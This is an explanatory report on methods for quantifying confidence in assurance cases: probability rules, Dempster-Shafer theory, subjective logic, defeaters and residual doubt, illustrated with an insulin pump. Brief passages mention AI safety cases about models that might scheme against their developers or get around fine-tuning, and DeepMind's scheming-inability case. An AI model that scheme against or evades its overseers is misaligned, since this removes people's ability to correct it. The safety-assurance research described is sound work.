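Suppose the pump prevents an overdose only if a sensor detects that the motor is too fast, the software reacts and the cut-off stops the motor. The claim above then needs all three subclaims to be true. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so they add up to 45% and leave 55% confidence. If they overlap as much as possible, the total doubt is only 20%. Confidence that all three subclaims are true is therefore between 55% and 80%, and it is 61.2% if the subclaims are independent. The conditional chain suits an assessor who can estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. For instance, if the same careful team built the sensor and the software, a working sensor is a reason to trust the software a little more.

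The product of doubts suits a different kind of argument, in which testing, automated code analysis and a formal proof each show that the software has no unreachable code. The conclusion is unsupported only if all three methods are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.3%. But if all three examined the wrong version of the program, they would all be wrong for the same reason. The independence assumption matters most when confidence is low. For two subclaims at 49% each, the product of doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%.

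A weighted average suits a claim about one occasion that could turn out in several ways, such as the claim that the next patient will receive a safe dose. Suppose 50% of patients are adults, 30% are children and 20% are infants. If the assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident that the pump is safe for these groups, respectively, their confidence in the claim should be the weighted average, 86.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use weighted averages for arguments over hazards, which is harder to justify. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from both together or anything else. Confidence in the three corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This figure is better understood as the share of the safety concern that the argument has removed. It cannot be the assessor's confidence that all three subclaims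 are true, because it is higher than the 80% confidence in the weakest. The average can be useful, but a reader who sees "90.5% confidence" next to "all hazards are controlled" will probably misunderstand it.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum of doubts and the product, but no longer do so for general use because both results fall as a case grows. With 20 subclaims at 99% each, the sum of doubts gives 80% and the product about 82%. An author who splits a vague claim into many well-supported ones could therefore get a lower figure than one who leaves it vague.

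Adding up the doubts is still useful because it gives a minimum confidence for the claim above, provided that the subclaims and sideclaim together guarantee that claim and the assessor's figures for them are right. Anyone who gives a higher figure has to justify an assumption about how the subclaims are related.

### How a sideclaim changes the result

The assessor combines confidence in the subclaims, then multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that the software has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 0.05 × 0.10, gives 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence. The sideclaim is that the two methods are different enough for their errors to be independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, the final figure is about 89.5%.

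This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding a second method seems to have weakened the case. That happens because multiplying by the sideclaim gives the argument no credit if the sideclaim is false. But even if the two methods overlapped completely, the assessor would still have the 95% confidence from testing. Allowing for that gives 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplication is more reasonable for a sideclaim such as "the hazard list is complete", since controlling the listed hazards is little evidence that a missing one is controlled.

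For subclaims with more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network like the one for software testing in the previous section. That network gave 99.5% confidence in the software, while averaging the confidence in the subclaims of a similar argument gave 96%. Somebody has to build each network by hand because the diagram of an assurance case does not show how its subclaims depend on one another.

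### A trial on an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier rules to part of an AI safety case. The top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Most of the case is an argument that the system can't help attackers much. But developers can't test for types of attack that nobody has invented yet, so the case also relies on a plan to watch for new attacks and take the system offline.

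Barrett and colleagues studied the claim that this would take at most seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The sideclaim is that these steps follow one another without delay.

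As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the subclaims. Each subclaim also had a sideclaim about its evidence, such as whether a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. After allowing for the sideclaims, confidence in the subclaims fell to 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these figures gives 21.8% confidence in the whole case. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence, because the doubts add up to 115%.

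Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that the product is exactly right here, because each subclaim assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. That makes 21.8% the confidence that every step meets its own deadline. The seven-day claim could be more probable, because a developer who updates the safety case in two days has extra time for the shutdown.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. This part of the case has seven uncertain elements: the three subclaims, their three sideclaims and the sideclaim about delays. If the assessor has the same confidence p in all seven, the product rule requires p^7 = 0.95, so p must be about 99.3%. The sum of doubts gives almost the same answer. Few people could be that sure that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day, and the whole case contains many more elements.

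### Estimates from a panel of language models

Human experts can estimate the figures at the bottom of a case, but they often disagree. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing them with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

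The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

They then asked the panel about eight defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a case. For seven of them, the panel put the probability that the defeater was justified at between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have a financial reason not to shut a system down. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. The figures of 48%, 81% and 56% did not come from the panel.

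When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was only four to seven percentage points. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. Seven quite different doubts also received nearly the same probability, which is suspicious. Developers may never find out whether a doubt about a safety case was justified, whereas forecasting questions eventually have known answers.

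### Separating ignorance from disbelief

A single probability cannot show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor who knows nothing about a cut-off might give it a 50% chance of working on the next demand, and so might an assessor who has watched it work 50 times and fail 50 times. Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic both distinguish these two cases.

In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, an observer looking at a blurry image of a traffic light might assign 0.6 to "red", 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any colour". The belief in yellow is zero, because the observer assigned none to yellow alone. The plausibility of yellow is one minus the belief that the light is not yellow, which is 0.4. The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance.

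For an assurance case, the assessor can divide belief about each piece of evidence into three parts, which add up to one: that it is sufficient (S), that it is insufficient (I), and undecided (U). Dempster's rule combines two independent sources:

S = (S₁S₂ + S₁U₂ + U₁S₂) / (1 − S₁I₂ − I₁S₂)

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reproduces an example by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. An analysis of possible faults scores 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for S, I and U, and test results score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The top of the formula is 0.66 and the bottom is 0.81, so the combined S is 0.815, which is higher than the S of either source alone. Dividing by 0.81 removes the 19% of belief on which the sources contradict each other, and researchers disagree about whether conflict should be treated this way. Bloomfield and Rushby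 take the many alternatives to Dempster's rule as a sign that nobody has settled the details.

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, expresses an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, again adding up to one. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume without any evidence. If r observations support a claim and s count against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

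disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The overall probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. The table uses a base rate of 0.5.

| Tests of the cut-off | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 98 successes and no failures | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

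Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend subjective logic to a whole case. Every claim and piece of evidence has an opinion, and every connection has two more: how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how far to believe it if the premise is false. The equivalent formula for ordinary probabilities is:

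P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | premise) × P(premise) + P(conclusion | no premise) × P(no premise)

Bloomfield and Rushby leave out the last term when they multiply by a sideclaim. Including it would solve the problem with testing and automated analysis, because the assessor could record that the testing counts even if the methods overlap.

In Herd and colleagues' example, belief in the three pieces of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because the connections are slightly uncertain too. An assessor can see from this that the reasoning needs work as well as the evidence.

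These opinions are made up for the example. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a large case would need very many of them, and that their main rules assume independent evidence. Several measurements of an AI model may rely on the same dataset. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, published in 2025, gave a way to include defeaters in such calculations, but the problem of shared evidence remains open.

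### Results that make no sense

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most of the original papers supported their method with a single example that gave a reasonable answer. Graydon and Holloway changed some details of those examples to look for unreasonable answers, and found them for nine of the methods. They could not test the other three this way because the papers had no example that could be reproduced or adapted.

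Strong subclaims can hide a weak one. Graydon and Holloway extended Ayoub's example to 21 hazards, with good evidence for each. The method gave a score of 0.801 for the claim that the developers had dealt with all of them. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a proof about one hazard, which made the proof worthless. The score fell only to 0.765, although one hazard might now be completely uncontrolled. Fuping Zeng and colleagues applied another method to a system with only four safety requirements. When confidence in one of them went from very high to very low, the calculated confidence in safety was still very high.

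The result can also depend on how engineers count hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one without changing the system or the quality of the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have divided the total for three hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the grouping of hazards has changed.

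Methods that multiply confidence values have the opposite fault. With 20 hazards, a method by Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski produced very low confidence in safety even when confidence about every hazard was high or better. It produced the same result for a system with almost no evidence about one hazard, so it could not distinguish ordinary small doubts from a serious gap.

One example is a Bayesian network that Xingyu Zhao and colleagues built for the claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated the known hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. When they raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, confidence in safety was 90.0%. Confidence in safety was therefore only 3.6 percentage points lower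 when the list was almost certainly incomplete than when it was almost certainly complete. Zhao and colleagues had called the probabilities behind this small difference "very arbitrary".

Some methods also use the wrong questions. A method by Sunil Nair and colleagues rates a hazard list on whether a second person checked it, whether the workshops have attendance records, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who were known to be incompetent but had worked separately and kept good records. The answer to every question was yes, so the method could give very high confidence in their list.

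### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because calculation comes last. Assessors must first decide that every subclaim is true and every step is sound, as the next section describes, so they would reject a case with a worthless proof before calculating an average. Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of sideclaims also deals with the hazard list. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, their rule gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

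This is a good answer to the extreme examples but not to milder ones. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 subclaims as true, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the last. The average is 97%, so the weak subclaim barely lowers it, while the product is about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as warning signs. An assessor who did so would notice the problem, but would still have to decide which of two very different figures for the same claim to believe.

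Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about counting hazards is less convincing. Graydon and Holloway's objection applies to a plain average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. That is true when one set of tests is divided among the ten claims, but ten hazards may each have their own evidence.

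The weighted average gives a better answer. If each of the ten new subclaims carries a tenth of the original weight, the result stays at 72.5% no matter how finely the author divides them. But somebody must then estimate how much each hazard contributes to the risk, and Graydon and Holloway complained that the methods they reviewed gave no guidance on choosing weights.

### The missing validation

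A method that avoids known absurdities may still be inaccurate. Bloomfield and Rushby report no study in which assessors used their rules on real cases, and Herd and colleagues offer only a worked example. Graydon and Holloway found just two attempts at empirical testing among the methods they reviewed.

Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments. The results of the researchers' method differed from the students' judgements by about one category on its verbal scales, and the students differed from their own earlier answers by nearly as much. But the researchers had used the same answers to tune the method, and nobody knows whether the students were right. To evaluate their own method, Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure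 accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests that would be more informative:

- Different people who apply the method to the same case should get similar results.
- Different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results.
- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method might do poorly on the first test, because two assessors who agree on every input could still disagree about whether three subclaims are independent. One could then report 90% and the other 99.7%. The last test is the most important. It is also the hardest to carry out, because serious accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

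Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 of them, 13 of whom had a negative view of numerical methods and only one a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could represent the quality of a piece of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves present the calculation as a supplement to other kinds of review. They suggest using it to compare two arguments, to find where a case is weakest, and to decide where more work would help most. These uses need less accuracy than a decision to accept or reject a system. But they also describe a formula that, like Rushby's calculation for possibly faulty software, puts the confidence figure directly into an estimate of risk:

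overall risk = confidence × risk if the case is right + doubt × risk if the case is wrong

Suppose the chance of a fatal overdose in a year is one in a million if the pump's case is right and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000 with 90% confidence in the case, and about one in 91,000 with 99% confidence. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the case is wrong, so mistaking 90% confidence for 99% changes the estimate by a factor of about nine.

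## How doubts are raised, answered and accepted

Most of the pump's estimated risk comes from the chance that its case is wrong, so an assessor needs to know where it might be wrong. A confidence figure of 90% doesn't show whether the remaining 10% comes from a faulty test, a doubtful inference or an overlooked hazard, and each needs a different remedy. The main alternative to a number is to list specific reasons why the case might be wrong and deal with each one.

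Engineers call such a reason a defeater. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards, because a defeater is a way for the argument to go wrong, just as a hazard is for the system. Searching for defeaters helps counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes.

### Three kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that contradict a conclusion from those that break the inference leading to it. Henry Prakken drew attention to a third kind, which attacks the evidence. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied all three to assurance cases.

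The claim in the pump's case is that the cut-off will prevent a fast motor from causing an overdose on a ward, and the evidence is that the cut-off stopped the motor in 500 tests. The table gives an invented example of each kind of defeater.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | Consequence if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | On one ward the motor ran too fast, the cut-off did nothing and a patient received 30% too much insulin. | The claim is false. |
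| Undermining | The evidence | The test rig recorded a pass whenever its own sensor came unplugged. | Nobody knows how many tests the cut-off really passed. |
| Undercutting | The inference | The testers used only new cut-offs, but hospitals keep their pumps for years. | The results are accurate but may not apply to older pumps. |

Only the rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. If either of the others is true, the cut-off may still work, but the assessor no longer has a reason to believe it does. Engineers can answer those two by repairing the rig and repeating the tests, or by testing some old cut-offs, but after a real failure they have to change the pump or the claim. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold. Its makers can fix it, or claim only that it works above freezing and tell users about that limit.

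An undercutting defeater often denies a sideclaim, in this case the sideclaim that the tests reproduced conditions on a ward. An author who has written specific sideclaims has therefore already listed many of the places to look for such defeaters. Rushby doesn't find the three categories very helpful and cares more that people challenge each step systematically.

### What a defeater does to a case

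In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby treat a claim as "unsupported" as soon as somebody raises a doubt about it, called a defeater, even before anyone has investigated the doubt. Every higher claim that depends on the doubted claim also becomes unsupported, but they don't treat those higher claims as false. If the cut-off fails, a nurse might still notice the fast motor and keep the patient safe, so the failure removes one argument for safety but doesn't prove that the patient is unsafe.

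The developers can restore the claim by refuting the defeater, perhaps with a log showing that the rig's sensor was never unplugged. Somebody may then challenge the log, and the developers would have to answer that challenge too. If the defeater is right, the developers must change the argument or the pump, unless they judge the problem small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters on record, because later reviewers will probably have the same doubts and can see how the developers answered them.

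### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed, bases confidence on removing doubts. The people writing an assurance case list the ways the system could be unsafe and try to rule out each one, instead of gathering support for the claim that it is safe. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned it into a count. If people have identified *n* reasons for doubt and removed *i* of them, the "Baconian probability" of the claim is *i*/*n*.

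Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the count with a program that has four blocks of instructions. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the program reaches it. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully.

| Reasons for doubt | Removed so far |
|---|---|
| Any of the four blocks might contain an error. | 3/4 |
| Running a block successfully might not show that it is free of egregious errors. | 1/1 |
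| The test oracle might be wrong, the test might have used another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran might be wrong. | 0/3 |
| Total | 4/8 |

The doubt in the second row disappears because the inference is true by definition. Goodenough and colleagues do not simplify 4/8 to 1/2, because the figure records what happened to eight particular doubts and does not mean that the claim is 50% likely to be true. If each of a program's four blocks has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of such errors before the test and a 99.9% chance afterwards. The test barely changes this probability, but it raises the count from 0/4 to 3/4. They find the count more informative, and it does draw attention to the untested block. But it does not show that the program was very probably free of such errors even before the test,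 which matters to somebody deciding whether to use it.

A more serious objection is that the count depends on which doubts people thought of. One team might list four doubts about the cut-off and remove them all, for a score of 4/4. A more careful team might list 12 and remove 10. Its score of 10/12 looks worse, although the second team has removed more doubts and knows about two problems the first team may have missed.

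Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their program has only two paths from start to finish, so an author who argued path by path would score the same test at 1/2 instead of 3/4. They conclude that nobody should compare counts from different arguments, and point out that one doubt remains either way. But the number remaining also depends on how the author divides the program. An author who argued instruction by instruction would have one doubt left for every instruction in block 3. The count also gives equal weight to far-fetched and likely doubts, a problem Goodenough and colleagues left for later work. The count can track a team's progress through a fixed list of doubts, but it is a poor measure of how much confidence the case deserves.

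People also disagree about whether removing a doubt should raise confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe one view that refuting a defeater only restores the confidence people had before the doubt was raised, and another that it should raise confidence above that level. Good's measure of evidence suggests that the increase should depend on the challenge. A search that finds no flaw is good evidence if it would probably have exposed one if there were one, but refuting a silly objection adds almost no support.

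### Indefeasibility

If the count cannot tell a team when it has dealt with enough doubts, something else has to. Rushby's answer is that the justification for the top claim should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can know directly that a system is safe, so the decision to accept it has to rest on a justified belief.
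2. A belief can have some justification and still be true only by luck, which is not good enough when lives depend on it.
3. A justification can fail because its evidence is weak or because it overlooks something relevant.
4. Stronger evidence solves only the first of these problems. However often engineers test the cut-off alone, they will not discover that a nurse's error and a fast motor can combine to cause an overdose.
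5. The justification therefore has to be complete as well as strong, so that nothing left out of it would change the decision.

The standard comes from the theory of knowledge. Plato equated knowledge with justified true belief, and philosophers generally accepted this until the twentieth century. In a 1912 example from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Edmund Gettier published further examples in 1963, which started a long debate about what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that the justification must also be undefeated, which roughly means that no further truth would destroy it. In Alice's case, the fact that the clock has stopped would destroy her justification.

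Lehrer and Paxson's condition concerns what is true, whether or not anybody knows it, so an assessor can't check it directly. Rushby therefore relaxes it to require that there be no new evidence that would change the belief or, "more realistically", none that the people involved can imagine.

### Unknown unknowns

People with little imagination can easily satisfy the relaxed version. The developers in Hawkins's example who forgot about allergic reactions might sincerely have said that they could think of no other hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the strict version at one point, writing that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. If they mean this literally, no case about a real system could qualify. Elsewhere they concede that nobody can be sure of having found every hazard, so anyone who breaks safety down by hazard is really arguing that "we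 know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

They reply that indefeasibility requires confidence that no important doubt remains, not certainty, and that this confidence has to come from a thorough search by several reviewers with different points of view. This is reasonable, but it makes the standard only as good as the search. Suppose a review team would find a serious flaw 80% of the time if there was one, and never raises false alarms. A review that finds nothing is then five times as likely for a sound case as for a flawed one, which is a weight of 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If a second, independent team with the same success rate also finds nothing, the ratio rises to 25. But two teams with the same training may overlook the same flaw, and few organisations know their success rate. They could estimate it by planting flaws for reviewers to find, although these would only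 be flaws that somebody had already thought of.

The search for objections is also much easier for some systems than for others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI coding agent that might scheme against its developers and to a future superintelligence. The routes to harm are easier to list for the coding agent. For a superintelligence that does not exist yet, failing to think of another objection is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

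### Doubts that remain

Developers cannot remove every doubt. If experience suggests that a system will never suffer more than two faults at once, they may design it to survive two, but a third is still possible. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such a doubt to stay in a finished case as a "residual doubt" if people have examined it, judged its risk low enough and recorded their decision.

Residual doubts can also concern a type of evidence. Tools that analyse code often raise warnings they can't resolve, and the people who check those warnings make mistakes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds doubts about events outside the developer's control, which monitoring after release can help to manage. Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter about a suspicion that the subclaims in a step don't establish the claim above them. They want the developers to investigate and eliminate this doubt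 because the consequences could be serious.

They sort the remaining doubts by risk, assuming the worst consequences in each case.

| Class | Definition | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself. | The developers must eliminate it or reduce its risk. |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. | Somebody must assess the combined risk. |
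| Manageable | The developers can keep the combined risk of a group of minor doubts below the threshold. | The doubts may remain. |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold together. | The doubts may remain. |

For example, 10 unresolved warnings that people have checked by hand might be acceptable even if 100 would not be. Warnings about programming style might be negligible however many there are.

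Every class depends on the threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby leave both the threshold and the estimates of risk to "best-efforts expert review", so the labels make the decision look more orderly than the guesses behind it. Suppose experts decide that the pump's residual doubts may together add at most a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal overdose per year. They find eight doubts and put each at one in 100,000, so the total is below the threshold and the doubts are manageable. But if the experts have underestimated the risks by a factor of 20, each doubt is significant by itself.

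These guesses matter because Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether an argument is sound, which they justify by assuming that the risks are insignificant. A developer under pressure could therefore rescue a failing case by reclassifying an awkward defeater as minor. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers a partial remedy.

 

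A 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case recommends that reviewers estimate the residual risk themselves before they read the developer's estimate. Google DeepMind had listed defeaters and called them important, but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers had to assume that the company considered the residual risk acceptable.

### Why acceptance can be withdrawn

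A decision to accept a system rests on what people know at the time, so new information can overturn it. If a hospital reports that a cut-off failed to stop a motor, the report is a new defeater that suspends the claim about the cut-off and therefore the top claim. Changing the motor supplier also raises a doubt, because the old test results may not apply to the new motor.

Aviation regulators act on new defeaters by ordering repairs or, in extreme cases, grounding a fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems, and the 737 Max in 2019 after two crashes involving its flight-control software. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the 737 Max may seem to discredit their account of why certification works. They answer that Boeing did not follow established safety requirements and that the regulator's oversight was weak.

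They also argue that the first approval of an airliner does not need to cover all its future flights. Aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion flights in total, but test pilots may have made only about 1,000 before approval. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence for perhaps six months of flights by a few aircraft. If those go well, they provide evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. On this account, a case that nobody updates becomes less well supported as the fleet grows, even if nothing goes wrong.

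Keeping a case up to date requires good records. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often record defeaters inconsistently, so the reasoning can be lost when staff leave. They propose a standard card for each defeater, based on 16 criteria. It lists who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerned, how the developers responded, what risk remains and what should prompt a review. In one of their examples, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A card could include a reminder to reconsider the claim before operators approve higher flights. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether they help other engineers.

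### What practitioners do

The study by Diemert and colleagues gives some idea of how people use these methods at work. They interviewed 19 practitioners found through their own professional networks. The participants had worked on assurance for an average of 16 years, in industries including cars, defence, aviation and nuclear power. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, and two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript. The analysts agreed on 57% of the detailed labels at first and 97% after discussion.

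| Finding | Participants out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used peer or independent review | 19 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| Used the results to communicate with others, such as managers | 14 |
| Used the results to support a decision to deploy a system | 6 |

One participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that it had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason to think that ordinary review can miss a lot.

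Participants also complained that they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters, whereas some other safety methods have rules for when an analysis is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby offer indefeasibility as the stopping condition, but this gives a team no way to recognise when it has reached that point. Some participants worried that resolved defeaters left in a case would attract criticism from readers who don't know the method. Others noticed that authors can reword ordinary claims as defeaters, which could make a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is.

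Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three also described projects it had harmed. The obstacles they mentioned most often were the extra work (13) and poor guidance (12). The sample is too small and too dependent on the researchers' contacts to represent the profession. The interviews also cannot show whether systems are safer when their assurance cases survive a search for defeaters.

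### Language models that search for defeaters

Language models could reduce the extra work, since they can produce objections in seconds. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* 

A 2025 paper calls such tools promising but notes that they cover a limited range of defeaters and rely on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* goes further by having language models review a whole case against formal rules, but it still keeps a human involved.

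Judging objections, or "defeaters", is harder than producing them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier project, 75 about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. One of the better defeaters was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. A weaker one cited the lack of any analysis of the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system, without identifying the claim this affected.

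The reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. On why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the reviewers gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had agreed about. They report an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.84 out of 1. They seem to have counted a match with either reviewer as correct, which is easy to achieve when the two disagree. Against one reviewer at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave 47 of the 50 CERN defeaters in the evaluation the top mark for describing the flaw, whereas one reviewer gave that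 mark to 23 and the other to 42.

They also report that the program improved agreement by about 40%. But they measured this on defeaters chosen because the reviewers had disagreed about them, so almost any other set of scores would agree better with each reviewer than the reviewers did with each other. The program's agreement with the reviewers on why the defeaters mattered was still close to chance.

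GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well write better objections, but that would not settle what counts as a good objection, which the two reviewers could not agree on. The scores also cover only the defeaters GPT-4 produced, not the important ones it missed. To measure those, researchers could plant known flaws in a case, or take cases for systems that later failed, and count how many flaws a model finds.

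## What it means for evidence to be enough

After the review, somebody still has to decide whether hospitals may use the pump. People usually ask whether it is "safe enough", which combines two questions. The first is how much risk is acceptable. This sets a risk threshold, such as a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal overdose in a year. The second is how sure the assessor must be that the risk is that low. This sets a sufficiency threshold, such as 99% confidence.

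A claim and the confidence in it are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares them to a weather forecast and the forecaster's record. "It will be sunny all day tomorrow" is a claim about the weather. If 19 out of 20 such forecasts turn out to be right, that is a reason for 95% confidence in the claim.

Developers can claim a lower failure rate from a given set of tests if they accept less confidence in the claim. If the pump's cut-off passes 299 tests without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 times. From the same tests, they can claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, but with only 26% confidence.

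Setting an acceptable level of risk also doesn't settle how good the evidence must be. An example safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* replaces Google DeepMind's undefined term "severe harm" with a numerical limit, which makes the risk threshold clear. But the case also includes Google DeepMind's argument that the AI system lacks certain dangerous abilities, and an earlier assessment had found the evidence for some of those claims weak. The limit on harm doesn't determine whether that evidence is enough.

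### How doubt adds to the risk

Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk, introduced earlier, connects the two thresholds:

R = P × R(ok) + (1 − P) × R(not ok)

P is confidence in the case, and R(ok) and R(not ok) are the risks if it is right or wrong. Suppose the chance of a fatal overdose in a year is one in a million if the pump's case is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. With 99% confidence, the overall risk is:

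0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the figure in the case. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so reducing R(ok) to one in ten million would lower the total by less than 1%.

| Confidence in the case | Overall risk | Share due to doubt about the case |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 99% | One in 9,900 | 99% |
| 99.9% | One in 91,000 | 91% |
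| 99.99% | One in 500,000 | 50% |

The formula also gives the confidence needed to meet a risk threshold T:

P ≥ [R(not ok) − T] / [R(not ok) − R(ok)]

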